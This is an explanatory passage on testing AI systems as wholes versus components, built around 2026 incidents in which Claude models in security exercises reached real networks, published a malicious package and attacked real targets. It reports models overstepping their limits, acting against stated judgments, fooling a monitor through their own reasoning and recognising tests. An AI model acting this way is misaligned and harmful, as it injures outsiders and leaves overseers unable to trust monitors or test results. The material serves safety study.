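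An AI model may respond differently each time it gets the same task, so one run of each configuration isn't enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs. At that rate, covering every pair takes about 7,500 runs, and testing all 625 configurations takes about 187,500. A developer could afford 7,500 short conversations, but 7,500 runs may be too expensive if each one is a day's work for an agent.

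The list of factors may also be incomplete, as with the train-control software. It might include whether internet access is on and whether the instructions mention it, but few people would think to add the possibility that the instructions are false.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

False instructions played a part in four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to find data hidden on a fictional network. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

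Other parts of the setup contributed besides the open connection. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as testers usually do to measure a model's capabilities. In one incident, the exercise had become impossible and the model repeatedly tried to stop, but the stop command didn't work.

The models contributed too. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real but kept writing that everything was simulated. Copies of the model that had not been working on the task were much more likely to interpret the same evidence as signs of a real system when Anthropic showed it to them one piece at a time. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning during the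 task biased. It also found the models reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. By September, the company had concluded that both the setup and the model's alignment had failed.

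Nobody can divide the blame into percentages, because neither the reckless model nor the open network causes harm by itself. If harm to outsiders counts as 1 and no harm as 0, a reckless model on an open network scores 1 and the other three combinations score 0. The formula for interaction effects then gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole result is an interaction. Either making the model careful or closing the network would have prevented the harm, and it makes sense to do both.

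Anthropic could still find out what affected each model's behavior by replaying the recorded runs with one thing changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In replays from this part of the run, it acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was years old barely changed this rate (67%). Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

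Anthropic also put other models into the same situations. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not take the harmful step.

| Model | Situation from Mythos 5's run | Situation from a research model's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% |

Opus 5 would have looked like the safest of the three models in a test of only the first situation and the most dangerous in a test of only the second. Each replay covered a single turn, and the model was usually continuing work that another model had begun, so the figures don't predict how often any of the three would cause an accident. They are good evidence that a model's level of caution varies with the situation.

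A separate incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the protections around the model and the model's behaviour as separate things to fix.

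In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then compared what models say with what they do. They edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from to show, in up to 16 ways, that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With more edits, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

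The size of the gap depends partly on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. But the result is a problem for tests that ask a model direct questions, which are among the cheapest and most common. With the same weights and the same facts, a model can answer correctly about a situation and then do the wrong thing in it.

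Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Only a few conditions had to occur together, so this was probably a low-order interaction, which covering arrays are good at finding. But nobody had known which combination to test, as with JHipster's six faults.

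### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

Developers usually put several safeguards around a model and expect one to catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. The chance that both miss an action is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an action *that the first has missed*. If the safeguards fail independently, the second number is still 10%, and together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second number is 100%, and together they still miss 10%.

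| How the blind spots overlap | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None of the misses are shared | 0 |
| Independent | 10 |
| Half of the misses are shared | 50 |
| All of the misses are shared | 100 |

Separate tests give the same result in every row, 100 misses for each safeguard. To find out which row applies, a developer has to run both safeguards on the same actions and count the actions that both miss. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness doesn't help much. If all three miss the same 50 actions, at least 50 will get through, although multiplying their miss rates would predict one. An attacker who discovers what those 50 have in common can get past all three safeguards every time.

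Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for multiplying small failure probabilities in this way and then ignoring the tiny result. This is dangerous whenever one cause can defeat several protections.

Anthropic found such a cause when it checked whether a monitor it uses on its own models would have caught the incidents. The monitor is another Claude model that reads a record of what an agent wrote and did. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's own restraint and the monitor were supposed to be two layers of protection, but both failed because of the same bad argument.

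Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm only because the agent had written that it was doing harm. Hiding the reasoning would have helped in the other case but hurt in this one, so a developer can't state the monitor's detection rate without specifying which model it is monitoring.

Other safeguards had different weaknesses. A filter that checks each action before an agent takes it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products would have stopped all three runs almost at once, but mainly because the exercises explicitly called for an attack. These results somewhat support using several safeguards, if someone tests them together on the behaviour of the model they are meant to guard.

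### Separate skills and whole jobs

Tests of AI often measure one skill at a time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists dozens of abilities that researchers could test, including selective attention, several kinds of memory and noticing one's own errors. It describes problem solving as a composite ability that relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning from context. Employers mostly want to know about composite abilities, and in particular whether the finished work is good enough to use.

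OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far the two kinds of result can differ. It scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

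The contrast shows that a model can solve nearly any mathematics problem and still be unable to do most jobs. It doesn't show that a model can have all the skills a job requires and still fail at it, because mathematics isn't one of the main skills that most of these projects need. A fair test of that claim would measure the model on the skills a particular project requires, use those measurements to predict how often it should succeed, and compare the prediction with how often it does.

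Even then, a large gap could arise without interactions. If an agent gets each of a project's 64 steps right 97.6% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 64 right 21% of the time. Those percentages happen to match the two scores, but nobody has shown that the projects work this way.

The two tests also have different standards. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, while a client judges a design on many things at once and may reject it for one visible flaw. The gap between the tests can also change over time. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. The effort setting matters because a score on whole jobs measures a model together with its tools and budget, and a better arrangement of these might raise the score without any change to the weights.

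### The systems view of AI safety

Kroll and colleagues think that AI research pays far too much attention to models. They start from Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system. Test scores for accuracy, bias, robustness or alignment describe only a component, so they are necessary but not enough to show that the system is safe. Kroll and colleagues conclude that research should give much more weight to how organisations work, for example whether critics have the standing to influence a decision.

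They also argue that a large model which does everything by itself still contains many parts, inputs and human choices, and that calling it one component only hides them. This is their reply to the obvious objection that such a model has no other components to interact with.

One of their examples closely resembles testing a model in one product and releasing it in another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX had already worked in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

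The point about test scores is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about organisations doesn't follow from it alone, and some of the historical evidence suggests otherwise. Kroll and colleagues stress that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and failed to act. Engineers who had studied the space shuttle Challenger's seals had warned that they might fail in the cold. That is a good argument for giving critics more authority, but in this case knowledge of the part was enough to predict the failure.

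A related argument is that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, which respond to attempts to control them. A city that builds a road to relieve congestion may attract enough new drivers to bring the congestion back. Similarly, people who want to misuse a model change their requests when a developer adds a filter, so a test run before release measures behaviour that the release will change. One proposed remedy is to use a greater variety of models, since models with different flaws are less likely to all fail on the same input. Critics reply that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, and that a city or developer that tries repeatedly can learn from each failure.

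People who favour testing components have three further replies. The most important is that a test of the whole system is also only a sample. Two groups of researchers built simulated exercises like the ones in the 2026 incidents and tried the same models in them:

| Model | Anthropic: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
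| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including creating a false identity, which probably explains part of the difference. Its automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which Anthropic warns may produce higher rates than a fixed exercise would. Both groups found Mythos 5 much worse than its successors. But a company could not have learned from either test alone whether Opus 5 misbehaves in a third of such tasks or a hundredth.

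The models may also recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that AISI's exercise was a test of its alignment, while newer Claude models raised it much more often. The newer models' better results could reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests, and the researchers say they can't confidently tell which. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A more complete imitation of the real system does not remove this problem, because a sufficiently capable model may look for whatever is still artificial.

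The second reply is that deployed systems keep changing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that users, surroundings and ways of failing all change after release, and recommends asking which claim a measurement supports and under what conditions. A company that replaces the model or rewrites the instructions can no longer rely on earlier tests of the whole system. It can often reuse tests of the parts it left alone, but only if the change doesn't affect how those parts behave. All testing has this problem, but it creates more work for whoever has to test everything again.

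Finally, testing components takes few resources and helps to locate causes. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions. One practised on tasks that were impossible to do properly, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version without this training did slightly worse in tests at the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. After the incidents, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on impossible tasks. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks that leaving this training out was a mistake.

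The later comparison tested models in 12 simulated scenarios and identified a likely contributing cause that could not have been isolated by watching the whole system. But Anthropic did not know that biased reasoning was worth measuring until a whole system had failed. The component tests took little effort partly because the researchers had already learned from the accident what to look for.

### What current practice and rules require

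The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and taking effect in stages, sets separate duties for models and systems. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must test the system for its intended purpose before putting it on the market and monitor it afterwards. A company that substantially modifies such a system must assess it again. The provider of a high-risk system can't meet its duties merely by citing the model supplier's results.

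In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk recommends measuring a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and monitoring both the system and its components once they are in use. It leaves organisations to decide how many configurations to try.

Leading developers now make separate claims about the model and the system around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is unlikely, and that monitoring, isolation and blocking would probably limit the harm from any misalignment. Splitting the argument makes it easier to check, much as assume-guarantee reasoning does for software. However, the two claims are less independent than their separate headings suggest, because the monitoring described in the report includes the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled.

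Since the incidents, Anthropic's pre-release tests have included an exercise with a misconfigured network and no permitted solution. Anthropic is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. New monitors halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and outside partners must meet security requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests.

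Neither the law nor the laboratories have settled how long a test result stays valid. *R-BED* (2026) proposes that organisations keep one record for each configured system, listing what they claim about it, the evidence for each claim, how independent that evidence is and when it expires. The proposal is a specification. Its labels show what an organisation has specified and tested, not whether the safeguards work.
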